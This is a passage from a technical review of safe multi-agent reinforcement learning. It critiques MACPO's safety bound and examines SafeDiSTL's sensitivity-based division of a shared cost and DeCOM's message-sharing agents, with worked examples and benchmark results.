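$$J_C^{i}(\bar\pi)\le J_C^{i}(\pi)+L_C^{i}(\bar\pi_i)+K^{i}\sum_{h=1}^{n}D_{\max}(\pi_h,\bar\pi_h)$$

in which the surrogate cost and K^i use only the advantages of agent i's own actions. Gu and colleagues justify this by letting an agent's immediate cost depend on the state and its own action. But its future cost also depends on what teammates do, because their actions help to determine the next state.

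An invented example shows the error. Robot 1 stands at a packing station, and its actions have no effect. Robot 2 takes either a slow lane or a fast lane. The fast lane brings it right up to the station, and in that state robot 1 incurs a cost of 1 and the game ends. If robot 2 raises its use of the fast lane from 50 to 60 per cent, robot 1's expected discounted cost rises from 0.495 to 0.594. All of robot 1's actions have a cost advantage of zero, so L_C and K are both zero and the bound implies that this cost cannot rise. If robot 1's limit is 0.55, the algorithm can make the team exceed it.

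The proof has an error where it applies the single-agent bound to the whole team. That bound requires the cost advantage of the joint action, but the paper uses the cost advantage of one agent's action.

### One cost, one allowance

Handling the cost exactly like the reward repairs the proof. The decomposition lemma applies to cost advantages too, so each agent's surrogate cost can take the earlier agents' changes into account:

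$$J_C(\bar\pi)\le J_C(\pi)+\sum_{h=1}^{n}\Big[L_C^{h}(\bar\pi_{1:h-1},\bar\pi_h)+K\,D_{\max}(\pi_h,\bar\pi_h)\Big]$$

Here K depends on the largest advantage of any joint action. The bound covers costs shared by the whole team as well as costs that belong to one agent. The team stays within the limit d if each agent's update keeps the running total at or below d. If the total starts at or below d, every agent can do this, because keeping its old policy adds nothing to the total.

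Suppose the team's cost is 20, the budget is 25 and three agents are about to update. If each agent checks only the cost from before the round, each may add 5, and the total can reach 35. If each agent is instead limited to what remains of the budget after the earlier updates, the first might add 3 and the second might lower the cost by 1, so the third can add at most 3, which keeps the total within 25. The first agent can use up the whole remaining budget, which is a good reason to draw a new order in every round.

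In MACPO as implemented, each agent's update accounts for how earlier updates in the round affect reward, but not how they affect cost. Each agent adds its own surrogate cost to the cost measured before the round and compares the sum with its limit. This works when agents have separate costs and teammates barely affect how each other's costs develop. When all three agents have the same team cost, the check allows the rise to 35.

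A later method, IsCPO (information-sharing constrained policy optimisation), handles a constraint that the agents share. According to Zheng and colleagues, its agents update in random order, and each passes optimisation information to the next so that later agents allow for the effect of earlier updates on the shared constraint. Zheng and colleagues also describe a shared-cost form of MACPO, in which the cost surrogates account for earlier agents' updates.

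### From the theorem to a program

Neural-network policies have too many states and parameters for the exact procedure. MACPO approximates the reward and cost by straight lines near the current parameters and the average KL divergence by a quadratic. For a parameter change x, each agent solves

$$\max_x\ g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad e+b^{\top}x\le0,\qquad \tfrac12x^{\top}Hx\le\delta$$

where g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, e is the current cost minus the limit, and H describes how quickly the policy changes in each direction. When both limits bind, the solution points along H⁻¹(g − μb), where μ is a price on cost. The program solves for μ afresh at every update, so it doesn't accumulate old errors as the price in a primal-dual method does.

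If an agent has two parameters, H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.005, then the step x can have a length of at most 0.1. With g = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), the best step without a cost limit is (0.1, 0), which raises the reward by 0.1 and the cost by 0.06. If the agent is exactly at its cost limit, the best step is (0.08, −0.06), which raises the reward by 0.08 and leaves the cost unchanged. In this case, μ = 0.6.

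If the agent is 0.3 over its limit, no step of length 0.1 can bring it back. The program then takes a *recovery step*, which reduces cost as fast as possible regardless of the effect on reward. In this example, the step is (−0.06, −0.08), which lowers cost by 0.1 and reward by 0.06, so the agent needs three such steps to return to its limit.

Linear approximations can be inaccurate, so the program also runs a *line search*, which tries the full step on the collected data and shortens it until the estimated reward improves and the estimated cost meets the limit. Those estimates come from learned critics and a finite batch. The actors receive only their own observations, whereas the proof assumes that they receive the state. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) presents a constrained joint update designed for agents with local observations.

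The trust region used in practice is also far too large for the theoretical bound to be useful. Gu and colleagues limit the average divergence to 0.0065 in most of their tasks, enough to move a 50:50 choice to about 56:44. With K at 39,600 as before, an update that reached this limit would have a penalty term of at least 257. The discounted cost can't exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1, so the bound gives no assurance. Any safety the implemented version achieves must come from accurate estimates, and only experiments can establish that.

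### What the test tasks charge for

To test both methods, Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which adds obstacles and costs to simulated walking robots, and a companion suite for robot arms called Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite. The agents usually control different parts of one body, such as two joints each in the four-agent version of the "Ant". The Safety-Gymnasium suite from Ji and colleagues added more tasks, and its algorithm library, SafePO, includes MACPO.

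| Suite | Task | What counts as cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo | Ant and ManyAgent Ant walk along a corridor | 1 for each step within 1.8 m of a wall or after toppling over |
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo | HalfCheetah runs in a corridor with moving bombs | 1 for each step within 9 m of a bomb |
| Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite | Robot arms lift or stack an object | 1 for each step with the gripper within 2 cm of the table |
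| Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite | Two arms put a peg into a hole | 1 for each step with the peg in a marked zone |
| Safety-Gymnasium, velocity | Walking robots, whole or divided among agents, run forwards | Based on the robot's speed |
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | A single robot reaches goals, pushes a box or presses buttons | Touching pillars or fragile vases, or entering hazard areas |
| Safety-Gymnasium, hands | Two robot hands throw and catch a ball | 1 for each step with a forefinger joint outside its permitted range |

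The walking tasks don't fit the paper's model. The agents share a cost that depends on where the torso is after they have all moved, so no agent's action determines it alone.

### The first results

Gu and colleagues ran nine MuJoCo set-ups and the peg task, with five random seeds each. They compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with three methods that ignore cost: MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO (a version of PPO in which agents update in turn). Episodes in the MuJoCo tasks lasted 1,000 steps. The cost limits were 0.2 for Ant, 1 for ManyAgent Ant, 5 for HalfCheetah and 30 for the peg task.

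MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, the two constrained methods, started from unsafe policies. They reached zero cost on all nine MuJoCo set-ups and almost zero on the peg task, while the other three methods largely violated the constraints. MACPO's cost fell more steadily early in training. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO and, on the Ant tasks, more than the unconstrained MAPPO. HAPPO earned the most on every task but violated the constraints many times. The paper shows these results mainly as curves, so the size of the reward differences is hard to judge.

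With zero cost under a limit of 5, the agents also used none of the cost they were allowed. These tasks show that the methods can learn to avoid obstacles, but they give little evidence of how well either method works close to a limit.

### Later comparisons

Ji and colleagues tested both methods on teams that had to limit their speed. One of them also co-wrote the MACPO paper, so the test isn't fully independent, but it gives little reason to suspect bias in MACPO's favour. The table shows reward as a share of unconstrained MAPPO's reward, and a cost above 1.00 is over the limit.

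| Task | MAPPO-Lagrangian reward | MAPPO-Lagrangian cost | MACPO reward | MACPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 agents | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Ant, 4 agents | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.28 |
| HalfCheetah, 6 agents | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Hopper, 3 agents | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Humanoid, 2 agents | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.30 |
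| Walker, 2 agents | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 1.21 |

MACPO exceeded the cost limit on four of the seven tasks, while MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within it on all seven. MACPO was clearly better only on the six-agent HalfCheetah, where it earned more reward and stayed within the limit. On Hopper and Walker, it earned less than half as much reward as MAPPO-Lagrangian and still exceeded the limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian used almost none of the allowed cost on six tasks, so it could probably have earned more reward without breaking the constraint.

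The approximations cause problems even with a single agent. In the same study, CPO exceeded the limit on 12 of 20 navigation tasks, compared with 6 for PPO-Lagrangian. However, CPO kept the walking robots within the limit on all six velocity tasks, while MACPO often exceeded it when several agents each controlled part of the body.

That pattern would arise if each agent used the full slack on a shared cost. But the two HalfCheetah results count against this explanation, because six agents should exceed the limit by more than two agents would, and the six had a much lower cost. An experiment that changed only how the slack passes between agents would settle the question.

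In 2026, Zheng and colleagues, who propose a competing method, also reported weak results for MACPO. They trained it with six seeds per task and the same number of simulation steps as the other methods. In their transport task, three agents push a package around obstacles to a goal. With one obstacle, MACPO never delivered the package. It avoided contact in 9.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 10.4 per cent for unconstrained MAPPO and 33.4 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian. MAPPO-Lagrangian delivered the package without contact in 7.0 per cent of episodes.

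Repeated recovery steps along a noisy cost gradient might explain that failure, because they give up reward without reliably reducing cost, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this. Excessive caution doesn't explain it, since agents that left the package alone would have kept it clear of the obstacle.

In the navigation task, four agents must stay close enough together to communicate on the way to a shared destination. Agents trained with MACPO did so in 4.4 per cent of episodes. This measure counts an episode as safe only if it has no violations, which is stricter than MACPO's limit on expected cost. In the traffic task, where agents control how many vehicles enter a congested central area, MACPO reduced overloading about as much as MAPPO-Lagrangian did and kept 47.6 per cent of MAPPO's throughput, compared with 42.5 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

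## SafeDiSTL: dividing a shared cost among the agents

Zheng and colleagues motivate SafeDiSTL with an example in which three warehouse robots push one large load towards a delivery point and meet an obstacle. To clear it, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. If the load hits the obstacle and all three robots receive the same penalty, the two that were making useful progress also learn to hold back, and the team deadlocks. SafeDiSTL keeps a single Lagrange multiplier on the cost, as MAPPO-Lagrangian does, but gives a larger share of the cost to robots whose actions had more influence on the violation.

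An equal penalty is right on average but noisy for each robot, as with MAPPO-Lagrangian's shared signal. Working out each agent's contribution is called *credit assignment*, and researchers first studied it for rewards.

### Credit for a shared reward

With a shared reward, an agent can do nothing and still benefit from its teammates' work. *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (2024) describes such "lazy" agents and avoids them by comparing the group's performance with and without each robot. A *difference reward* makes a similar comparison but replaces only the agent's action, for example with standing still. As *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) explains, computing it requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and a good default action can be hard to choose.

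COMA, the 2017 method from Foerster and colleagues, needs neither extra simulations nor a default action. It asks a central critic how the return would change if one agent acted differently:

$$A_i(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid h_i)\,Q\big(s,(a_{-i},a_i')\big)$$

The term a₋ᵢ stands for the teammates' actions, which stay fixed. The sum is the *counterfactual baseline*, the average value over the actions agent i could have taken. It doesn't depend on the action the agent took, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and returns one value for each of the agent's own actions. For a warehouse robot that means five outputs, whereas a critic with one output per joint action would need 15,625.

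The lifting game shows how this works. Suppose each robot lifts half the time, and apply the same formula to reward and to cost:

| Outcome | Reward advantage, robots 1 and 2 | Cost advantage, robots 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both lift | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Only robot 1 lifts | 0 and −0.5 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Both wait | 0 and 0 | −0.5 and −0.5 |

When robot 1 lifts alone, the formula attributes the missing reward to robot 2 and the closed aisle to robot 1. A team-wide advantage would give both robots the same numbers.

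Changing one agent's action at a time doesn't reveal rewards that require several agents to act together. When both robots wait, neither could have earned anything by lifting alone, so the reward advantages are zero. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by writing the team's reward as a sum of parts, each earned only when a particular subset of agents cooperates.

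### What changes when the signal is a cost

COMA's formula works for cost without any change, but the agents' cost advantages don't add up to the team's cost. When both robots lift, the aisle closes at a cost of 1, yet each robot's cost advantage is zero because the other robot alone would have closed it. These zeros are correct for the gradient, but they don't divide the cost between the robots. A budget limits the team's total cost, so a method that assigns each agent a share needs a way to keep the shares consistent with that total.

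A learned cost critic also has to estimate the cost of actions that the robots did not take. As training succeeds, violations become rarer, so the critic has fewer examples to learn from. To divide the cost, SafeDiSTL instead measures each robot's influence by differentiating through the simulator, and it scales the robots' individual costs so that their average equals the team's cost.

### A safety rule with a margin

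The rule is written in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for requirements on how quantities change over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". SafeDiSTL uses rules of the form "always satisfy all of these conditions", for example "always keep the package at least 2 cm from every obstacle".

Each condition j has a margin gⱼ, which is negative when the state breaks the condition. For the package, it is the distance to obstacle j minus 2 cm. The *robustness* ρ of an episode τ is its smallest margin over all steps and conditions:

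$$\rho(\tau)=\min_t\min_j g_j(s_{t+1}),\qquad C(\tau)=\max\big(0,-\rho(\tau)\big)$$

The episode's cost C is therefore the size of its worst violation. SafeDiSTL spreads this cost over time by giving each step a cost equal to any increase it makes in the worst violation so far. If five steps have violations of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, their costs are 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0 and 0.1, which add up to the worst violation, 0.6.

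This cost does not depend on how long a violation lasts. A package that scrapes an obstacle for 200 steps incurs the same cost as one that touches it equally deeply for a single step. After a deep collision, shallower ones add nothing to the cost for the rest of the episode. Other tasks might need a different cost, such as those where every second of contact causes damage.

### From influence to individual charges

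Next, the program calculates how strongly each action affected the episode's robustness. With ρ̃ for a smooth version of ρ, the *sensitivity* of agent i at step t is the length of a gradient:

$$z_{i,t}=\Big\|\frac{\partial[-\tilde\rho(\tau)]}{\partial a_{i,t}}\Big\|_2$$

The derivative passes through all later states, so it captures delayed effects such as a push that sends the package into an obstacle several steps later. But it holds the other recorded actions fixed, so it leaves out how the robots would have reacted to a different push.

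Smoothing is useful because an exact minimum depends on only one margin. If two margins are 0.10 and 0.12, the derivative of the exact minimum with respect to the second is zero. The smooth version, with its sharpness parameter set to 50, gives them weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The program uses this version only for derivatives and calculates the cost from the exact margins.

It then divides each increment Δcₜ in proportion to the sensitivities at that step:

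$$w_{i,t}=\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}},\qquad \tilde c_{i,t}=N\,\Delta c_t\,w_{i,t}$$

Suppose two agents have sensitivities of 3 and 1 when the worst violation grows by 0.4. Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so their costs are 2 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6 and 2 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2. The mean cost is still 0.4, which is what each agent would receive under an equal split. If all sensitivities are close to zero, SafeDiSTL splits the increment equally.

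Dividing each cost increment when it occurs can charge the wrong agent. Suppose robot 1 shoves the package towards a shelf and lets go, and only robot 2 is touching it when it hits. Robot 1's shove had a high sensitivity, but there was no increment to divide at that moment. At impact, robot 2 has the higher sensitivity and takes the charge. The weights also describe influence on the whole episode's robustness, so the charge for a first scrape can be divided mainly according to who influenced a deeper collision later.

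### Two kinds of cost critic and one price

A local cost critic uses one agent's observation to predict the future costs assigned to that agent. A central cost critic uses the full state to predict the future cost increments before they are divided among the agents. Training penalises any difference between the mean of the local predictions and the central prediction. Each actor trains on the team's reward advantage minus the Lagrange multiplier times its own cost advantage, which comes only from the local critic.

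Both critics, but not the actors, also receive the worst violation so far. Without it the critics could not predict the cost, because a violation of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the cost of an episode with no earlier violation but adds nothing if the worst violation has already reached 0.5.

SafeDiSTL updates λ using the mean undivided cost of complete episodes, because the budget applies to the team. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the two agents above have no further charges. The team's cost of 0.4 is within budget, so λ should fall. Using agent 1's charge of 0.6 would raise it instead. SafeDiSTL also caps λ, so a team that needs a higher value to meet the budget can stay over it.

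Any safety limits that apply to a single robot, such as keeping its body away from walls, have separate critics, budgets and Lagrange multipliers. A robot assigned a small share of the shared cost for the package must therefore still meet its own limits.

### How the division can mislead an actor

Sensitivity measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction. If one robot pushes the package into a shelf while another, with equal influence, pulls it away, both receive the same charge. The second robot can still learn to pull the package away, because actors learn from how their charges differ from the critic's estimate. If it pulls harder, the violation shrinks, and so does the robot's charge.

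The signal becomes misleading when an action also changes the agent's share. Suppose one action by robot 2 leads to an increment of 0.4 with a share of 25 per cent, and another to an increment of 0.3 with a share of 50 per cent. The second action is better for the team, but it raises robot 2's charge from 0.2 to 0.3. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the total cost does not make the resulting gradient an unbiased estimate of the shared-cost gradient.

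Even constant shares can shift the solution, because they count each agent's influence on the cost twice. In an invented one-step task, two robots choose efforts x₁ and x₂, the reward is √x₁ + √x₂, and the cost, 3x₁ + x₂, may be at most 12. The best choice is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 9, for a reward of 4. The ordinary cost gradient is already three times as large for robot 1 as for robot 2, and SafeDiSTL's weights of 0.75 and 0.25 make it nine times as large. Training then settles at x₁ ≈ 0.14 and x₂ ≈ 11.57, which meets the cost limit but gives a reward of only 3.78.

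In a smooth problem with one shared reward, every agent should put the same penalty weight on the cost at the optimum. Unequal shares therefore introduce a bias, and they help only if they reduce noise enough to outweigh it. For agents with different rewards, *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents LiRA, which learns the shares that maximise the sum of the agents' rewards. LiRA tests each proposed division in several short training runs, measures the resulting rewards and discards the runs. This does not require differentiating the simulator, but each agent's share is the same in every state.

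LiRA had the highest average total reward in four tasks with between 3 and 400 agents. In one, three buildings shared a limit on electricity use. LiRA gave larger shares to the two that were cooling too much, and in the episode examined in detail, those buildings saved electricity and became more comfortable. But the results were sensitive to tuning. Cao and colleagues tried six nearby settings on this task, and three did worse than equal shares.

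### What the experiments found

Zheng and colleagues tested SafeDiSTL on the same transport, navigation and traffic tasks as MACPO, again with six training seeds for each method. The transport task has one to three obstacles. In navigation, the agents must stay in contact while passing through two gaps in rows of obstacles. In traffic, six outer regions feed the central area, which becomes congested above about 8,786 vehicles.

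For transport and navigation, the table gives *safe success*, the percentage of episodes that reach the goal without any violation. For traffic, it gives completed trips as a percentage of MAPPO's. The "equal split" column is an ablation of SafeDiSTL that divides the same increments equally.

| Task | MAPPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO | Equal split | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, 1 obstacle | 8.8 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 35.6 |
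| Transport, 2 obstacles | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Transport, 3 obstacles | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Navigation | 0.8 | 32.8 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 43.9 |
| Traffic | 100.0 | 42.5 | 47.6 | 78.6 | 71.4 |

The paper's headline gain of 1.6 to 5.1 times in transport is over MAPPO-Lagrangian. The gain is largest with one obstacle, where SafeDiSTL still fails in almost two thirds of episodes. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL leads by 1.3 points, which is weak evidence of an improvement because the standard deviations across seeds are 2.3 points for SafeDiSTL and 1.0 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. SafeDiSTL also kept the package clear in only 17.4 per cent of the three-obstacle episodes, against 21.2 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

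The improvement of 11.1 per cent reported for navigation is in percentage points, and the relative gain is about 34 per cent. It came from SafeDiSTL's agents reaching the goal more often, in 71.9 per cent of episodes against 53.0 for MAPPO-Lagrangian's. Compliance was slightly worse, as SafeDiSTL's agents stayed connected throughout 54.7 per cent of episodes and MAPPO-Lagrangian's throughout 56.6 per cent.

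The traffic gain of 50 to 68 per cent is relative to MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. SafeDiSTL spent 0.3 per cent as much time above the congestion limit as MAPPO, and the equal split spent 0.5 per cent as much. The equal split also completed about 10 per cent more trips than SafeDiSTL, so dividing the cost by sensitivity can't explain the traffic gain. One possible reason is that a vehicle from any region adds the same amount to congestion, so unequal charges have little benefit.

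Comparisons with MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO also test several differences at once. SafeDiSTL trains one actor on data from all agents and uses increments of the worst violation as its cost, whereas those two baselines train a separate actor for each agent and use a cost for every step. Comparing SafeDiSTL with the equal split is a cleaner test of how the cost is divided, because both use the same actor design and the same cost.

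In transport, that test strongly supports SafeDiSTL. When there was one obstacle, the equal-split team kept the package clear of it in 74.4 per cent of episodes but delivered the package in only 0.5 per cent, much like the deadlock in the opening example. SafeDiSTL kept the package clear in 82.0 per cent and delivered it in 42.2 per cent. With three obstacles, the comparison is less favourable to SafeDiSTL. Equal-split teams kept the package clear far more often, in 62.2 per cent of episodes, but never delivered it.

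Some of the equal split's failures may come from a badly tuned Lagrange multiplier. When Zheng and colleagues updated the multiplier with Adam, an optimiser with adaptive step sizes, safe success with one obstacle rose from 0.2 to 5.6 per cent. In traffic, the same change removed almost all the benefit of the constraint, and the team spent as much time above the limit as plain MAPPO. In navigation, an equal split of a per-step cost reached 12.0 per cent safe success, compared with 2.6 per cent in the table. SafeDiSTL's lead in transport and navigation is larger than any of these differences, but a test that tuned the multiplier separately for each version would be more convincing.

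The experiments do not include a COMA-style baseline for cost, although it is an obvious alternative. It would also give each agent its own signal, would be unbiased if the critic is accurate, and would not need derivatives of the simulator.

### When derivatives are not available

SafeDiSTL needs a differentiable simulator, at least during training. Contact is a problem because forces can change abruptly when two objects touch, so the transport simulator smooths them. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating sensitivities by changing actions slightly and rerunning the simulator. With three robots, two force components each and 500 steps, this takes about 3,000 extra runs per training episode, though each run can start at the step where it changes an action.

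Sensitivities also depend on the units of the actions. If two robots have equal influence per newton, but a command of 1 produces twice as much force in the first, the first has twice the sensitivity. The robots in the experiments have identical controls, so this matters mainly for teams whose robots have different controls.

Distinguishing individual agents may be unnecessary in very large teams. *Constrained multiagent reinforcement learning for large agent population* (Ling, Singh and colleagues, 2022) considers problems in which only the number and type of agents matter, for example, the number of ships in each part of a harbour. For 100 identical ships in ten zones, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to place individual ships but only about 4.3 trillion possible sets of counts per zone. This simplification doesn't suit three robots with one load, because it matters which robot is on which side.

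Ling and colleagues found that standard Lagrangian methods perform poorly in this setting because they don't identify the agents that contribute most to violations. The team developed fictitious MARL (multi-agent reinforcement learning) to identify these agents. In tests on maritime traffic and vehicle routing, it needed far fewer samples than the previous best methods.

*Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* replaces the individual agents with a distribution over the population. Its bound on the resulting error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of agents, so making the team 100 times as large reduces the bound to one tenth.

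## DeCOM and Co2PO: agents that share information when they act

The methods so far give agents extra information only during training. Some collisions still happen however long the agents train, because to avoid them a robot needs information that it never receives when it acts.

Two robots use a blind junction in the warehouse, where neither can see the other. In each round, each robot independently has a parcel for the far side with probability 1/2. A robot that crosses always delivers its parcel, but if both cross in the same round, there is one collision. Let p and q be the probabilities that robots 1 and 2 cross when they have a parcel. On average, the team then delivers (p + q)/2 parcels and has pq/4 collisions per round.

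To rule out collisions, p or q must be zero, so one robot never crosses and the team delivers at most 0.5 parcels per round. A rule that robot 2 always gives way is safe, but it makes robot 2 wait even when nobody is coming. To deliver 0.75 parcels per round, the team must average at least one collision every eight rounds (p = 1 and q = 1/2). A better critic can't raise the collision-free limit or lower this collision rate.

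If robot 1 sends robot 2 one bit indicating whether robot 1 has a parcel, robot 2 can cross only when robot 1 has none. The team then delivers 0.75 parcels per round without collisions. A shared coin could not achieve this because it can assign turns but carries no information about whether the robot whose turn it is has a parcel.

### What a message changes

With messages, agent i's policy becomes πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ, mᵢ), where mᵢ is everything it has just received from teammates. The agents still draw their actions independently once the messages have arrived. But given the observations alone, the joint policy is an average over possible messages:

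$$\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_m P(m\mid o)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i,m_i)$$

This average is usually not a product. In the lifting game, if robot 1 tosses a coin and sends the result to robot 2, the pair earns 0.5 within budget instead of 0.086. Messages can therefore remove a duality gap as well as give an agent information it lacks.

Such teams can be more or less decentralised. Each robot computes its own action, and no central machine issues commands. But if every robot instantly broadcasts everything it observes, each one can run a copy of the same central controller, and the team again depends on a fast and reliable link. Calling a team "decentralised" is more informative when messages are short, reach only a few neighbours and are not essential for safety. An engineer can check whether safety depends on messages by cutting the link during a test. The ablations of DeCOM and Co2PO do not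 test this, because they train a separate team without messages.

### DeCOM: sharing a provisional action

In DeCOM, each agent makes its decision in two stages. Its *base policy* fᵢ reads the agent's observation and draws a provisional action bᵢ, which the agent sends to its neighbours. Its *perturbation policy* gᵢ then reads the observation, the agent's own provisional action and those of its neighbours, and computes a correction. The agent carries out

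$$a_i=b_i+\kappa\,g_i(o_i,\,b_i,\,b_{\mathcal N_i}),\qquad b_i\sim f_i(\cdot\mid o_i)$$

where κ sets the size of the correction. (The original symbol is λ, which here stands for the price on cost.) The actions are continuous, such as a speed or a direction.

Suppose robot 1 provisionally chooses 1.0 metres per second at the junction and robot 2 chooses 0.8. After the exchange, robot 2's correction might be −0.8, so it stops. The agents exchange only provisional actions, not observations or final decisions. Robot 1 can therefore tell that robot 2 was going to enter, but it has to rely on what both learned in training to predict who will yield. The agents also have to wait for one round of messages at every step before they act.

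Yang and colleagues regard these messages as having an explicit meaning, unlike the coded messages in many other methods. Training doesn't guarantee this, because an agent's correction can undo its provisional action. The base policy can therefore learn actions that are useful mainly as signals.

### How DeCOM divides reward and cost

DeCOM uses central critics for reward and cost, both of which take the state and the joint action as input. It updates the base policies to increase the team's return. The gradient also passes through the neighbours' corrections, so an agent learns how its provisional action affects what its neighbours do. The perturbation policies ignore reward and reduce the squared excess over each limit:

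$$\mathcal L_j=\big[\max(0,\;J_{C_j}-D_j)\big]^2$$

If there are several limits, each update addresses the one the team exceeds by the most. Once the team meets every limit, this loss is zero and the perturbation policies stop changing. Partway through an episode, the program estimates the total cost by adding the cost so far to the critic's prediction of the rest. The early algorithm of Diddigi and colleagues left out the cost so far.

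Dividing the work in this way removes the need to weight cost against reward, but the two updates can work against each other. Suppose one agent takes the action a = b + g, where b and g are single numbers. Its reward is −(a − 2)², its cost is a, and the limit is 1, so the best permitted action is 1. The base update raises b in proportion to 2 − a, and the perturbation update lowers g in proportion to a − 1. With small steps of equal size, the two balance at a = 1.5, which is over the limit, while b keeps rising and g keeps falling.

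If the perturbation takes steps three times as large, a settles at 1.25. A fixed penalty on the squared violation, weighted by the ratio of the step sizes, gives the same result. The agent returns to the limit if the perturbation runs until it converges after every base update. In the experiments, Yang and colleagues gave the perturbation one step per base update, which had worked best among the few settings they tried. A correction that takes b as input could also learn to cap the action at 1, but the training rule does not ensure this.

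### What the convergence theorem covers

Chen and colleagues object that DeCOM's convergence result covers only the perturbation policy for a fixed base policy, not the full algorithm. In the invented case above, this is the difference between reaching a = 1 and settling at 1.5. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the gap, claiming only that they observed the full algorithm converge in experiments.

Even the limited claim is too strong. The theorem states that, for a fixed base policy, exact costs and small enough steps, the perturbation policy comes close to the smallest violation it can achieve. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth but not that it is convex. A smooth loss can have a local minimum that is not its lowest point and at which the team is still over its limit. If training starts there, the gradient is zero and the perturbation policy never changes.

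The proof mistakenly drops an error term on the grounds that the step size is small. Halving the step size halves this error in each step, but the theorem then allows twice as many steps, so the total error may not shrink.

According to another theorem, the best DeCOM team achieves the same return and costs as the best team of ordinary local policies. The proof assumes that both parts of the policy have access to the full state, although the agents receive only observations. DeCOM can do at least as well as ordinary local policies, because it becomes one when every correction is zero. It can also do better, so the theorem understates the benefit of the messages. In the lifting game, for example, robot 1 can draw its provisional action at random and robot 2's correction can copy it, so that both lift or both wait.

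### From four agents to 500 vehicles

Yang and colleagues tested DeCOM on four tasks. In two, three hunters and a bank collect treasure, either with limits on time spent in three unsafe regions or with a requirement that all four agents travel the same distance. In another, five sensors turn to follow moving objects and incur a cost for turning. The largest task simulates 500 ride-hailing vehicles in Chengdu, using about one million orders from November 2016.

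The simulated city has 103 hexagonal cells, and each episode covers a morning in 36 steps of ten minutes. A driver's action is a set of three weights, which score nearby cells by the number of idle drivers, the number of orders and the time. Each driver sends these three numbers only to its neighbours, the vehicles in adjacent cells. If the fleet of 500 is evenly spread, each driver has roughly 30 neighbours.

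The table compares full DeCOM with two versions that send no messages. In the "own action" version, the correction depends on the agent's observation and provisional action. In the "observation only" version, it depends only on the observation.

| Task | Measure | Limit | Full DeCOM | Own action | Observation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure, unsafe regions | Reward | – | −1.24 | −1.20 | −0.74 |
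| | Cost, region 3 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Treasure, equal distances | Reward | – | 3.76 | 4.36 | 3.37 |
| | Unfairness | 0 | 8.11 | 9.22 | 8.05 |
| Sensors | Reward | – | 58.41 | 51.93 | 34.67 |
| | Turning cost | 20 | 58.90 | 32.88 | 58.19 |
| Vehicles | Revenue | – | 19,287 | 18,668 | 19,005 |
| | Mismatch with demand | 90 | 89.11 | 105.57 | 97.33 |
| | Income unfairness | 60 | 62.99 | 89.61 | 70.40 |

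Messages did not help in the unsafe-regions task. All three versions met all three limits, and the one with the least information had the highest reward. This is unsurprising, because each agent can measure its own distance to the unsafe regions. An unconstrained team had a reward of 1.67 and a Lagrangian baseline had −1.52, and both broke every limit.

No version came near the limits in the equal-distance and sensor tasks. For equal distances, Yang and colleagues also varied κ and found the least unfairness, 8.11, at the smallest setting, 0.01, compared with 15.06 at κ = 2. With κ at 0.01, the correction can change an action that ranges from −1 to 1 by at most 0.01, which can do little to enforce a limit. The unconstrained team's unfairness was only slightly higher, at 8.91.

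The vehicle task is the strongest case for sharing messages, because drivers who know where their neighbours intend to go can avoid all heading for the same busy cell. Full DeCOM had the highest revenue, 1.8 per cent above the unconstrained team's, and the lowest constraint costs. Yang and colleagues write that it satisfied both limits, but its income unfairness of 62.99 is about 5 per cent over the limit of 60. Its mismatch with demand is less than one point under its limit, with a standard deviation of 3.5.

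Each of these vehicle results comes from only three training runs, and one comparison suggests that chance affects them considerably. The "own action" version gives the correction more information than "observation only" does, so it should do at least as well, but its mismatch with demand was 8.2 points worse. That difference is as large as the one between "observation only" and full DeCOM.

### Co2PO: writing only when risk is near

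DeCOM agents send a message at every step, including when nobody is near. In Co2PO, Patel and Truong instead let a prediction of danger decide when an agent writes to a shared board. An agent goes through four operations:

1. Its *hazard predictor* estimates the probability that it is about to incur a cost.
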